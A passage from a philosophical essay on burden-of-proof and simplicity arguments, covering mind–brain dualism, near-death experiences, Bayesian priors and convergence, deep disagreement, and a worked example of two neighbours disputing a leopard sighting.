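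The idealist also has to *deny* that there is matter, and the razor of silence does not take him that far.

### Which appeals survive

Smart's use of the razor succeeds only if physicalists can explain away what Mary seems to learn and simplicity is a sign of truth in such matters. If both conditions hold, identity explains the correlations better than a set of extra laws does. The same conditions apply to Papineau's use of parsimony against epiphenomenalism. Someone who accepts Huemer's view of simplicity will reject the second condition, and so would have no reason based on simplicity to choose between identity and extra laws.

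The argument from the mind's dependence on the brain does better, because it rests on evidence that could have turned out differently. It counts heavily against the view that a mind can think without a brain. But physicalists who cite brain damage against property dualism, including Gertler's, hardly weaken it at all.

Deviatko's request for equal standards is the one appeal to the burden of proof that holds up. It requires physicalists to give a reason for thinking that a zombie is impossible, and dualists to give one for thinking that it is possible. If neither has a good enough reason, neither view wins by default.

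## How an appeal to either rule can presuppose its conclusion

Anyone who claims to win by default has to justify treating their view as the default. In *NDE’s, burden of proof, and Ockham’s razor*, the blogger Ian Wardell (2019) argues that sceptics about an afterlife fail to do this. He discusses near-death experiences, in which people who have come close to death sometimes report that they left their bodies, travelled through a tunnel, saw a brilliant light or felt deep peace. Wardell had read the comments on a Guardian article about such experiences. Many commenters wrote that anyone who takes the experiences as a sign of an afterlife bears the burden of proof, and many wrote that the simplest explanation is that the brain produces them. Wardell thinks both claims assume what the commenters needed to show.

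### Wardell's argument about the burden

He begins with the rule that whoever asserts must prove. The article's author had not said that there is an afterlife, whereas the readers had said that the brain alone explains the experiences, so by this rule the burden was theirs. But sceptics can use a better rule, which places the burden on whoever contradicts established science. Wardell's reply to that rule goes roughly as follows:

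1. Believers in an afterlife bear the burden of proof only if an afterlife contradicts what science has shown.
2. An afterlife contradicts what science has shown only if science has shown that the brain produces consciousness.
3. Whether the brain produces consciousness is the point at issue.
4. So anyone who puts the burden on believers for this reason begs the question.

The first premise is too strict. A claim can need unusually good evidence because it is improbable, even if it contradicts nothing. Pigliucci and Boudry say that alien visits to Earth are possible but exceedingly improbable, and they think this improbability is enough to put the burden of proof on ufologists.

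The second premise conflates the claim that the brain *produces* consciousness with the claim that human mental life requires a functioning brain. Sceptics need only the second claim, which Keith Augustine, who co-edited a large collection of arguments against an afterlife, calls the *dependence thesis*. In a discussion on The Brains Blog's *Dualism and the Afterlife*, he points out that property dualists and at least one kind of substance dualist can accept this thesis. Wardell holds that science could not show, even in principle, that the brain produces consciousness, because nobody can conceive of a mechanism. But people can discover that one thing depends on another long before they know how. More than a century before anyone isolated vitamin C, for example, naval doctors knew that lemon juice prevented scurvy.

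Even the dependence thesis does not strictly contradict an afterlife. William Hasker, a philosopher who reviewed Augustine's collection, suggests in the same discussion that a person might receive a replacement brain after death. Still, the thesis would make an afterlife much less likely unless there were some other reason to expect a replacement.

The third premise is true, but it does not support the conclusion, because an argument can rest on a disputed premise without begging the question. If sceptics can support the dependence thesis with facts that believers also accept, they have argued for it rather than assumed it.

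### Evidence from injured and drugged brains

They do have such facts. The Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* quotes many of them from a chapter by Augustine and Yonatan Fishman. Children's minds mature as their brains do. People with Alzheimer's disease lose their memories and much of their personality as connections between their brain cells deteriorate. Damage to one small region of the left hemisphere can leave a person unable to name tools but able to name other things.

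Augustine offers an analogy in which someone sorts facts, each printed on a strip of paper, into two trays labelled "minds require brains to exist" and "minds do not require brains to exist". Each strip goes in the tray whose label makes the fact more to be expected, and Augustine has little doubt that the first tray will fill up. The effects of general anaesthesia seem to belong there too. If a mind could think without a working brain, some patients might remember thinking throughout an operation even though they could not feel or move, but patients usually remember nothing.

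Citing the effects of dementia, injury and anaesthesia requires no assumption about what happens after death, and Wardell does not deny that damaged brains lead to damaged minds. These effects can therefore make the dependence thesis more probable without begging the question.

It is harder to say how much more probable. Augustine and Fishman borrow a comparison from John Stuart Mill. Nobody can remove the Moon to see what would happen to the tides, but we can observe that the tide rises higher when the Moon is closer. Similarly, they argue, more damage to the brain leaves less of the mind, so we should expect total destruction to leave nothing. The comparison supports them less than it seems to, because the Sun also raises tides. Without the Moon, tides would be less than half as high, but there would still be tides. Such a pattern shows that one thing contributes to another, but not that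 it is the only contributor. It is reasonable to infer from damaged brains what happens to the mind when the brain dies, but the inference goes beyond the data.

Wardell exploits this gap by suggesting that the brain may transmit or filter consciousness without producing it. He compares the brain to a window. Someone inside a building can see the sky only if the glass is reasonably clean, but if she goes outside, she no longer needs the window and sees the sky better. The parapsychologist John Palmer, whom Augustine quotes, says that dualists predict the correlations between brain and behaviour "every bit as much as materialists do". *Saving Our Souls From Materialism* likewise denies that dualists should expect the mind to depend less on the body than it does. If they are right, the Bayes factor is 1, so Augustine's evidence favours neither dualism nor materialism.

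### Predicting the facts or making room for them

Augustine replies that anybody can force a theory to fit the facts by adding assumptions to it. The philosopher Michael Sudduth gives an example in *Falsification, Simplicity, and Survival*. Suppose someone says that a supremely powerful being made the world and wanted everything in it to be purple. One green leaf refutes this. If the believer now says that the being wanted only *some* things to be purple, the theory accommodates the green leaf but no longer predicts what colour leaves should be.

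Every theory needs extra assumptions to connect it to observations. Philosophers of science call these *auxiliary hypotheses*. To predict where Neptune would be, Le Verrier had to assume certain masses for Jupiter and Saturn, which astronomers could work out from the orbits of the two planets' moons without knowing anything about Neptune. Sudduth calls this kind of auxiliary *independently testable*, which means roughly that people can find a reason to accept it that does not rely on the theory, on its denial, or on the observation they want to explain. He objects that arguments for survival after death need many auxiliary hypotheses that nobody has tested independently, though he is not defending materialism.

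The window theory has trouble explaining why brain injuries and drugs sometimes alter a person's character, since a dirty window spoils the view without altering the character of the person looking out. Augustine thinks that if the mind were separate from the brain, the drug PCP should not impair a person's moral judgement, as it does. Hasker answers that this is only Augustine's opinion about how closely two interacting things can be connected, and that a mathematician may get a wrong result because of a fault in her computer.

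But the mathematician can say afterwards that her reasoning was sound. People who recover from a drug rarely say that they were judging wisely all along and that their brains garbled the message. A defender of the window theory can reply that memories also have to pass through the brain, so nobody would remember the wise judgements. This may be true, but it looks like an assumption added to explain the missing reports.

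Suppose that the window theory, before anyone adds to it, leaves it at even odds whether each of four things depends on the brain: memory, reasoning, mood and moral judgement. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them do is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

The probability of all four facts is 1 on the dependence thesis and 1/16 on the window theory, so the evidence favours dependence by a factor of 16. Someone can bring that factor down to 1 by building all four facts into the window theory from the start, but she then has to explain why that version was probable before she knew the facts. Property dualists faced the same question over brain damage.

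The window theory could regain support by predicting something sceptics would not expect, and a reader whom Sudduth answers thinks it does. If consciousness comes loose from a failing brain, some dying patients should become more lucid, and there are reports of *terminal lucidity*, in which confused patients become clear-headed shortly before they die. Sudduth asks why this should happen only in some cases, and in which. A broken window may give a better view than a dirty one, but the theory's defenders would have to say how much damage clouds the mind and how much clears it. As it stands, lucid patients count in the theory's favour without confused ones counting against it. No one can work out a Bayes factor without some idea of how many lucid patients the theory leads us to expect.

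People who hold such theories also disagree about what would survive. Sudduth cites the psychologist Charles Tart for the view that we should perhaps not expect our ordinary personalities to survive. Most believers hope for more. *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated* asks what kind of afterlife it would be if people took the effects of a stroke with them. On the window theory, they would leave the damage behind, which is a reason to hope the theory is true.

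### A neuroscientific model and its critics

Scientists sometimes give grounds for Wardell's complaint. In *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*, Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025) combined earlier physiological, psychological and evolutionary theories in a model called NEPTUNE. The model focuses on cardiac arrest, after which 10 to 23 per cent of survivors report a near-death experience. When the heart stops, the brain runs short of oxygen, carbon dioxide builds up and the brain becomes more acidic. Nerve cells then fire more readily and release large amounts of the chemicals that carry signals between them. In suffocating rats, levels of one of these chemicals, serotonin, rose to between 100 and 200 times normal.

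In the model, different chemicals produce different parts of the experience. Serotonin may bring calm by acting on one type of receptor and may cause visions by acting on another. Dopamine may make the visions seem more real than ordinary life, and noradrenaline may help fix them in memory. Martial and colleagues call the model theoretical at present and admit that they do not know which of these processes are necessary or sufficient.

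They left dualist theories out of their discussion because such theories lack empirical support from neuroscience and because "a fundamental tenet of neuroscience asserts that human experience arises from the brain". The first reason is a claim about evidence, which a dualist can check and dispute. The second is the claim that Wardell says is at issue. The tenet adds nothing to the evidence if it only sums up what neurologists have learned from injuries and drugs, and it needs an argument if it goes further.

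The tenet is harmless as a working rule, since a neurologist looking for a mechanism has to proceed as if there were one. But a model she finds under this rule gives her no reason to reject a rival she never compared with it. Martial (2025) seems to accept something like this in *Reply to ‘Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research’*, since the reply places dualist theories in religion and philosophy, outside the group's empirical focus.

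The group has a better argument in another exchange, with the critics O'Grady and Varghese, who wrote that near-death experiences occur while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is inactive. In *Reply to ‘Limitations of neurocentric models for near-death experiences’*, Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025) answer that doctors often infer this from a flat electroencephalogram (EEG), and that an EEG is poor at detecting activity deep in the brain. They add that if a patient's heart stops and starts again, the patient's brain has not died. A dualist can accept both points and remain a dualist, because they concern what an EEG measures and what doctors mean by death. Nobody has established whether the experiences happen before the heart stops, while it is stopped, or as the patient recovers.

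Other critics dispute the model's details. Bruce Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova of the University of Virginia praise the work but say it ignored some contrary evidence, according to UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say*. They argue that hallucinations with neurological causes typically involve one sense, whereas people recall seeing, hearing, smelling and touching things in near-death experiences. They also say that volunteers did not believe they had left their bodies when researchers electrically stimulated a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. Martial's group had already admitted that the effects of such stimulation do not exactly match the experiences, perhaps because it affects one small spot rather than the whole brain.

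In *Near-Death Experiences*, Pehlivanova and Greyson (2025) consider whether the experiences challenge the assumption that consciousness is solely a product of the brain. Gaps in NEPTUNE would not show that they do, because failing to explain something one way is not evidence for another explanation. Similarly, Sudduth says that refuting materialism in general would remove an objection to some kinds of survival, but would not provide evidence for survival.

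### Whether the razor needs finished theories

Wardell objects to using the razor in this dispute because it compares theories, and neither side has one. Sceptics cannot explain how a brain could produce experience, nor can believers explain how a soul is connected to a body.

Sudduth similarly complains that believers often call survival simpler after comparing the bare claim that people survive death, which explains almost nothing, with a detailed rival that includes all its assumptions. A fair comparison would include the assumptions on both sides. Sceptics would make the same mistake if they compared the bare phrase "the brain does it" with a detailed account of souls and their powers.

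But we can apply Ockham's razor before either theory is finished. A detective, for example, can prefer one burglar to two before she knows how anyone got in. In *Near-Death Experiences*, a set of notes, the philosopher Fisher points out that hallucination, false memory and fraud are well-understood processes that our picture of the world has to include anyway. Wardell presumably agrees that people hallucinate, so he has little reason to object.

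But he can deny that such processes are enough. Pigliucci and Boudry adopt the philosopher Robert Brown's definition, on which a thing is superfluous if and only if the simpler hypothesis can still be true without it. A sceptic who calls the soul superfluous must therefore already think that the brain can do everything without it. A dualist who believes that no arrangement of neurons could feel pain will say that the simpler hypothesis is false. The razor cannot settle this disagreement, because it applies only once somebody has shown that the simpler hypothesis is sufficient.

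### Wardell's reversal

After criticising the readers for shifting the burden of proof, Wardell argues that "if anything" it should fall on those who deny that the experiences point to an afterlife. He gives two main reasons.

Wardell thinks the most compelling argument for annihilation is that consciousness fades gradually to nothing as people approach death. But people who have near-death experiences often say that they were more conscious than ever before, and Wardell finds it incongruous that consciousness should peak and then drop straight to zero.

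This reason does not beg the question, since a sceptic can accept that people say such things, but it is weak. The reports come from people who did not die, and they may describe a time when the brain was recovering. A peak followed by nothing is also quite common. An old light bulb often flashes brightly as its filament breaks, and the flash is not evidence that the bulb will keep shining. Martial and colleagues mention recordings from four dying patients, two of whom showed a surge of coordinated brain activity near the end, but nobody could ask those patients what, if anything, they felt.

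Wardell's other reason is that sceptics seem unable to explain how a brain could produce consciousness, whereas the problem of connecting a soul to a body does not seem intractable to him. Here he does make the readers' mistake. Many sceptics think that experiences simply are brain processes, in which case there is no production to explain, and Wardell relies on separate arguments of his own against this view. Someone who has not accepted those arguments has no reason to accept the burden of proof, just as a dualist has no reason to accept it because of a tenet of neuroscience.

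Wardell does not press the point, however. He says that "one should not win by default" and that he disapproves of either side declaring itself correct because the other has not proved its case.

### A test for circularity

Wardell ends by saying that because appeals to the two rules so often presuppose a position, the prospect of a fruitful exchange is "forlorn". That is too gloomy, because people can check whether a particular appeal does so. They can take the premise that sets the default and ask: *can its supporter defend it with evidence that the opponent accepts independently of the conclusion?*

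A sceptic who says "believers have the burden, because everything we know about brain injury suggests that minds need brains" passes the test, but one whose only reason is that "consciousness comes from the brain" fails it. The test applies to the reasons people give, so two sceptics with the same opinion can get different results, and a person who fails can often try again with better reasons.

The test for circularity should also count evidence that the opponent would accept by the standards he uses elsewhere. Otherwise, a stubborn opponent could make every argument look circular by refusing to accept any evidence. If a flat-Earther dismisses all photographs from space as forgeries, people who cite them have not begged the question. He presumably trusts photographs of other things, so he should explain why these are different.

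People can also agree about the evidence but disagree about what it supports, as Wardell and Augustine do about dementia. They then have to apply the test again to each side's reasons for thinking that dementia is or is not more likely under one theory than the other.

Hasker accuses Augustine of a subtler kind of circularity. Augustine wants to decide whether there is an afterlife from empirical evidence alone, without relying on anyone's broader worldview. He notes that the geneticist Francis Collins, a Christian, kept his faith out of his genetics. Hasker agrees about Collins's genetics, but says that treating scientific evidence as the only source of knowledge about the world assumes naturalism, roughly the view that nature is all there is. If God exists, an afterlife is more probable for several reasons, and Hasker thinks that people with serious reasons for believing in God may take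 this into account.

Each side is right about a different question. Sudduth (2024), in *The Augustine-Braude Bigelow Survival Debate*, recommends the statistician Richard Royall's distinction between what the evidence supports and what we should believe. Augustine can ask what the evidence from neurology supports without taking a position on God. But if he wants to conclude that an afterlife is improbable all things considered, he also has to address the other considerations, if only by arguing that they are weak.

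### Two people with the same evidence

Royall's distinction corresponds to two terms in the odds form of Bayes's theorem. The Bayes factor measures how strongly the evidence supports one hypothesis over another. The posterior odds, which also depend on the prior odds, represent how strongly we should believe one hypothesis relative to the other.

Suppose that an experiment with hidden targets in hospital wards gave a result 50 times as probable if people can perceive without their bodies as if they cannot. A sceptic had given this ability a prior probability of 0.001, and an undecided reader had given it 0.5. For the sceptic, the odds become

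1/999 × 50 = 50/999

which is a probability of 50/1,049, or about 5 per cent. For the undecided reader, they become

1/1 × 50 = 50

which is a probability of 50/51, or about 98 per cent. If both think that a claim needs a probability of 90 per cent, the reader will say that believers have met their burden, and the sceptic will say that they have hardly begun. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and they agree completely about the strength of the evidence.

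More evidence brings them together, as long as each new result is independent of the others and also has a Bayes factor of 50:

| Results so far | Sceptic | Undecided reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 99.96% |
| 3 | 99.2% | over 99.99% |

A sceptic's low prior begs the question only if nothing supports it except a refusal to believe the conclusion. If a disease affects one person in a thousand and a positive test result has a Bayes factor of 50, a patient who tests positive has about a 5 per cent chance of having the disease. The doctor who tells him so has not assumed that he is healthy, because she took her prior from the disease's frequency, which he can look up.

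Someone can misuse even a well-supported prior by counting the same facts twice. For example, a sceptic who has already lowered the probability of an afterlife because of dementia cannot then cite dementia as new evidence against it.

In another post, Wardell says that if the correlations between mind and brain make it more or less certain that the brain produces consciousness, then near-death experiences cannot be evidence of an afterlife, however impressive they seem. This would be true if the correlations made it completely certain. The sceptic in the example was initially 99.9 per cent certain that people cannot perceive without their bodies. The first result was still evidence that they can, because it made the ability nearly fifty times as probable as before, although still improbable.

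A prior of zero is different, because

0 × 50 = 0

and the same holds for any other Bayes factor. Two more results would have persuaded the sceptic, but a million would not move someone who started at zero. To tell a believer that he has the burden of proof, when no possible evidence would count as meeting it, is to end the inquiry while appearing to invite it. A prior of 1 has the same effect in the other direction. Pigliucci and Boudry make an exception for hypotheses that are logically incoherent, which do deserve a zero.

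### Letting experts set the prior

An agreed way of choosing priors would help if they matter this much. The rules of probability require only that a person's probabilities fit together, for example that those of a claim and its denial add up to 1. Pigliucci and Boudry would prefer objective priors, but these exist only for a limited range of problems, such as estimating how common a genotype is in a population. For disputed claims about aliens or unknown energies, they propose that everyone use the prior that the relevant experts agree on.

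The obvious objection is that ufologists are experts on UFOs and agree that aliens are visiting us. Astrologers could likewise claim to be experts who agree that astrology works. Pigliucci and Boudry reply that scientists in different fields recognise each other's expertise, and that ufologists have not yet persuaded the scientific community that they have any. The relevant experts are therefore those "already inside the established club".

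A ufologist will object that the club's members choose one another, and Pigliucci and Boudry's reply does not really answer this. They deny making truth depend on membership, but they would need a reason to trust the members that does not come from the members themselves.

Ufologists have reason to trust astronomers, because they can see for themselves that astronomers predict eclipses to the second. Few ufologists dispute how far away the stars are. At its present speed, the space probe Voyager 1 would take more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun. This supports a low prior probability for alien visits with facts that ufologists accept, though it does not prove that no one could make the journey faster.

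Each group may be expert on a different part of the question. Someone who has interviewed witnesses for thirty years may know better than any astronomer how often people mistake Venus for a spacecraft. That knowledge bears on the Bayes factor of a sighting, while the astronomer's bears mainly on the prior, so neither group has to be treated as the experts on the whole question.

The proposal works less well for an afterlife. Neurologists can say what a stroke does to memory, but if dualist theories belong to religion and philosophy, as Martial replies, then agreement among neuroscientists is not agreement among the relevant experts, and philosophers do not agree. Hasker notes that most Western philosophers who believe in an afterlife are theists and most who do not are atheists, so a survey of them would largely measure their opinions about God.

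Pigliucci and Boudry say in a footnote that when experts are silent, the burden arguably falls on whoever makes a new or interesting claim. This test gives no clear answer in the dispute over an afterlife, because belief in an afterlife is far older than neuroscience and both sides find their own claim interesting.

### Nothing as the default

Questions, like arguments, can presuppose a default. In 1714 the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked why there is something rather than nothing, and added that "nothing" is simpler and easier than "something". Swinburne has similarly written that the most natural state of affairs would be for nothing to exist, neither a universe nor a God. Both men think the existence of anything needs an explanation, and their explanation includes God's creation of the world.

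The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum objected in a series of papers in the 2000s that asking why there is something rather than nothing assumes that nothingness is the default. On this assumption, nothing would have existed unless something had interfered, so the existence of a world needs an explanation. Grünbaum traced the assumption to the Christian doctrine that God made the world out of nothing, and thought that people who do not share the doctrine have no reason to share the assumption.

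He compared it with an old mistake about motion. Aristotle's followers believed that a body on Earth comes to rest unless something keeps pushing it, so they had to ask what keeps an arrow moving after it leaves the bow. In Newton's physics, a body continues at the same speed in a straight line unless a force acts on it. The arrow's continued flight needs no special cause, and physicists ask instead what slows it down. The earlier question had seemed compelling only because of a false belief about what happens naturally.

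Observation showed that Aristotle's followers had the wrong default for motion. Nobody can observe how worlds behave when left alone, so it is hard to see what evidence could show that they tend to be empty. Leibniz argued that an empty world would be simplest, and it is true that no theory posits less than the theory that nothing exists. But the razor applies only when other things are equal, and the probability of our observations if nothing exists is zero. To conclude that we should have expected an empty world, Leibniz needs the further premise that, even before there is any evidence, simplicity is a guide to what would exist. Swinburne accepts a principle of that kind, but Grünbaum did not, so for him the argument fails the test for circularity.

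Leibniz also offers another basis for asking why there is something rather than nothing. Just before he asks, he states the principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. Someone who holds that every fact has an explanation can ask the question without treating nothing as the default, because on her view, if there were nothing, that would need an explanation too. Grünbaum's charge does not apply to this version of the question. But this version depends on the principle of sufficient reason, a large claim that a critic may ask her to defend.

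One can also treat the existence of something, rather than nothing, as the default. Van Inwagen has argued that there are infinitely many ways for a world to contain something and at most one way for it to be empty, so if all these possibilities are equally probable, the probability of nothing is zero. But a follower of Leibniz would reject the assumption of equal probability, because he thinks the empty world's simplicity makes it more probable. Van Inwagen's premise about equal probability therefore needs independent support, as does Leibniz's premise about simplicity, and we cannot support either by observing how many worlds are empty.

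## What disputants can still settle

Fogelin made an older and more general case than Wardell's for pessimism about such exchanges. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), he held that argument cannot resolve some disagreements, however honest and careful the two sides are.

### Fogelin on deep disagreement

He begins with a quarrel about shopping. A man takes a particular road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion wants to leave the supermarket until last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. The man mentions the traffic, and she replies that it is Saturday. They can argue like this because both know the roads and both want the fish to be fresh. In a normal argument, people also share procedures for settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, but if one of them rejects record books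 in general, there is little point in talking to him.

Fogelin calls a disagreement *deep* when it comes from a clash of framework propositions, the underlying principles that usually stay in the background. An argument can be heated, or drag on because someone is stubborn, without being deep.

One of Fogelin's examples is the dispute over racial quotas. Opponents say that quotas are unfair because they help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters can accept this and reply that white people as a group wronged black people as a group, so one group owes something to the other. The two sides may agree about the history and the statistics and still disagree about whether a group can have a moral claim. Fogelin does not see how anyone could settle that disagreement.

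He considers the suggestion that they state the framework propositions openly and argue about them directly. But he thinks they would find a whole system of beliefs and habits supporting each proposition. He quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. Wittgenstein wrote that we could give them reasons, but "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

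On Fogelin's account, people who have a deep disagreement may still be able to discuss other things, and he doesn't say that such disagreements are common. Someone who thinks conserving natural resources is impious because the second coming is near might still be an expert on short-term leases. The dispute over mind and brain seems to be a mixed case. Physicalists and dualists accept the same neurology and largely the same logic, but some of them disagree about how much to trust simplicity or the way pain seems, and those disagreements may be deep.

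### Replies to Fogelin

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, answered that arguing often produces shared beliefs, so people do not need all of them at the start. They can show hidden strengths in their own view and hidden weaknesses in the other. In the quota case, they might look for arguments that do not depend on whether groups have rights, or negotiate a policy that both sides can live with for a while. Lugg sees no satisfactory resolution at present, but thinks one is possible and perhaps likely.

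He also rejects the advice that disputants should always retreat to what they both accept, because a person who does this sets aside information she thinks is relevant. She begs the question if she repeats considerations her opponent has already challenged, but not if she offers new ones, even if her opponent then challenges those too.

Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, gives a different reply. Suppose two people disagree about who won the World Series in 1955, and each has an equally good encyclopedia that supports his answer. Until they find out which book is wrong, both should suspend judgement, whichever book each of them read first. Doing so resolves their disagreement, though not the question of who won. Feldman thinks the same holds for the claim that groups have moral standing. A person's evidence supports the claim, counts against it or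 is neutral, and if it is neutral, he should suspend judgement.

Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that suspending judgement is a weak sort of resolution. She draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi, who described how two people, one certain of h and the other of not-h, may both drop their claims to begin an inquiry. They then agree only that h is either true or false, which is uninformative. Henderson calls an argument *productive* if it increases what the parties agree on, and takes Fogelin to be asking whether argument can do that. Two people who suspended judgement before they began arguing, and still do ten years later, have resolved their disagreement in Feldman's sense without having a productive argument.

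Henderson is right that Feldman does not answer this question. But Feldman's reply still matters for disputes about the burden of proof, in which each side wants to keep its belief until the other refutes it. If the evidence really is balanced, neither side may keep its belief.

The hardest disputes to settle are about principles of evidence. Melchior (2024) reports in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement* that the philosopher Michael Lynch calls a disagreement deep if, among other things, the parties accept different basic methods for finding the truth, share no further principle that would decide between them, and can defend their methods only with circular arguments. For example, someone who trusts an oracle might defend it by asking the oracle whether it is reliable.

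Even then, the two sides may be able to compare results. If the oracle and the physicist both predict the time of the next eclipse, anyone can watch the sky to see which prediction is right. This would not help with questions that only the oracle claims to answer, but a long run of bad predictions should make a believer less confident in its answers to those questions too. Duncan Pritchard, whom Melchior also discusses, thinks that people can resolve deep disagreements "side-on", by starting from beliefs they share and changing the wider set of beliefs around the disputed one.

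Melchior reports that most theorists agree with Fogelin that deep disagreements are rationally irresolvable. But they do not all mean the same thing by "deep", and Melchior proposes that philosophers drop the term and study the different kinds of disagreement separately. Dale Turner and Larry Wright distinguish two claims that Fogelin conflates: that argument cannot resolve some disputes, and that no rational means can. The second does not follow from the first, because someone who cannot be argued out of a belief may still reasonably give it up after an experiment.

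### When shared evidence brings people together

Bayes's theorem gives some reason to hope that disputants can come to agree. In the hospital experiment, a sceptic and an undecided reader started far apart but agreed after three results. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains it, if two people give zero probability to the same things and see the same evidence, they will eventually assign similar probabilities to all future events.

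Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 60 per cent of the time. Each head then favours the biased coin by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the combined factor is

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

Someone who started at 999 to 1 against the coin being biased would still think bias very unlikely. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the factor in favor of bias is over 500 million, so hardly anyone's starting odds would matter unless they had given bias a probability of zero.

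The theorem concerns only predictions of what people will observe, and two people can agree on those while disagreeing about what underlies those observations. Hylas and Philonous, for example, already expect the same experiences. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* also mentions Gordon Belot's complaint that convergence theorems require people to be arrogant, because they must be fully confident of succeeding at things they typically fail at.

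Another theorem about agreement comes from the economist Robert Aumann. According to *Change My View?* (2026), if two rational people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. The theorem does not help people whose priors differ, as they do in most of the disputes over who has the burden of proof.

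#### Doubts about the evidence

The coin example also assumes that both people know how likely heads is under each hypothesis. In real disputes they may not. Suppose a laboratory keeps reporting some surprising effect. If the laboratory is sound, it will always report the effect when the effect is real and will report it 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. But there is a 20 per cent chance that a hidden fault makes it report the effect every time, whatever the truth. For n positive reports in a row:

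P(reports | effect) = 1

P(reports | no effect) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05ⁿ

Suppose one person puts the chance that a laboratory is faulty at 20 per cent, and a faulty laboratory would report the same result whether or not the claim were true. For this person, one report has a Bayes factor of about 4.2 and two together have a factor of about 4.95, but no number of reports can bring it to 5. For someone who puts the chance of a fault at 1 per cent, the limit is 100. If both began at even odds, the first person's confidence in the claim will level off at about 83 per cent and the second's at about 99, and more reports from the same laboratory won't bring them closer. They need a report from a different laboratory or a way to check this one for faults.

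Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, describe a university president deciding whether to promote a candidate. The head of department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it by the candidate would impress her, and five might impress her more. But if the candidate had two thousand, she would begin to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

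"Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning" proves that for any standard model of learning, some vanishingly small amount of doubt about what the signals mean can leave two people with significantly different beliefs, even after endless evidence. Whether doubt has this effect depends on how much probability people leave for surprising frequencies of evidence, and in one class of cases the disagreement disappears as the doubt shrinks to zero. The result at least shows that two people can share all their evidence, reason well, and still disagree.

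Shared evidence can even push people further apart. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, imagines two people who are unsure which economic policy and which immigration policy are best. L leans towards the liberal policy on both and H towards the conservative one. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. One set of probabilities that fits the example is:

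| Best policies | L before | L after | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal economic, conservative immigration | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative economic, liberal immigration | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

L's probability that the liberal economic policy is best has risen from 5/8 (3/8 + 1/4) to 3/4, and H's has dropped from 3/8 to 1/4. The same happens with immigration. Neither has made a mistake, and repeating the evidence will not help, because it is equally likely in the two cases that remain. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, likewise conclude that rational people can polarise even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

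### Restating a claim about the burden

It helps to know what a disagreement is about before collecting more evidence. "The burden is yours" does not make this clear, because people say it for several different reasons. Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish burdens that rest on prior probabilities, on one mistake being worse than the other, and on a smaller point within a larger argument. They also describe how a burden moves as each side says what evidence we should expect if its opponent's view were true. Disputants can use these distinctions by asking the speaker to give the reason for the burden instead of using the word.

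| Reason for assigning the burden | Restated claim | What the other side can ask |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is improbable | "I give it about 1 per cent before we look at this evidence" | What is that figure based on? |
| Evidence is missing | "If it were true, we would probably have found X by now" | How likely were we to find X? |
| A mistake would be dangerous | "Acting as if it were false could cost this much" | Which action, and what would the precaution cost? |
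| Someone has left a point unanswered | "You said Y, and I doubt it" | What would be enough to establish Y? |

The last row covers local burdens of proof. Some people who deny man-made climate change say, for example, that climate scientists agree only because their funding depends on it. Pigliucci and Boudry reply that those who make this charge must produce evidence for it, no matter who has the burden on climate change as a whole.

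#### The leopard on the moor

Ruth thinks a leopard lives on the moor near her farm, because she saw it one evening. Her neighbour Tom does not believe it. He says she has to prove it, and she says he has to explain what she saw.

When asked for his reason, Tom says that leopards do not live wild in this country and that he would have put the chance at one in a thousand. Ruth says one in ten, because a private zoo nearby lost a leopard when it closed. Tom doubts that. This is a local point that Ruth raised, so she looks up the zoo's records. They list two leopards, only one of which went to a new owner. Tom accepts her figure of one in ten, which is odds of 1 to 9.

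They still disagree about what she saw. Ruth thinks she was 20 times as likely to have such a sighting if there was a leopard as if there wasn't. Tom thinks she was only twice as likely, because people often mistake dogs for big cats in bad light. So Ruth now puts the odds of a leopard at 20 to 9, or 69 per cent, and Tom puts them at 2 to 9, or 18 per cent.

Tom adds that the farmers' cameras have taken no pictures of a leopard in a month. He thinks there was a 90 per cent chance that they would have if one was there, while Ruth says 50 per cent, since most of the cameras point at gates. The missing pictures therefore multiply his odds by 0.1 and hers by 0.5:

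Tom: 2/9 × 0.1 = 1/45, or about 2 per cent

Ruth: 20/9 × 0.5 = 10/9, or about 53 per cent

They know which two numbers they still disagree about, and they can investigate both. They could move the cameras, and they could walk a black Labrador across the same field at dusk and ask people at Ruth's window what it is.

In the meantime, Ruth wants to shut the lambs in at night. That would cost £6 for the week, and they agree that a leopard, if there is one, would take about £400 worth of lambs. The precaution is worth it if the probability of a leopard is above 6/400, or 1.5 per cent. Both of them think it is, so Tom helps her shut the gate, though he still thinks there is no leopard.

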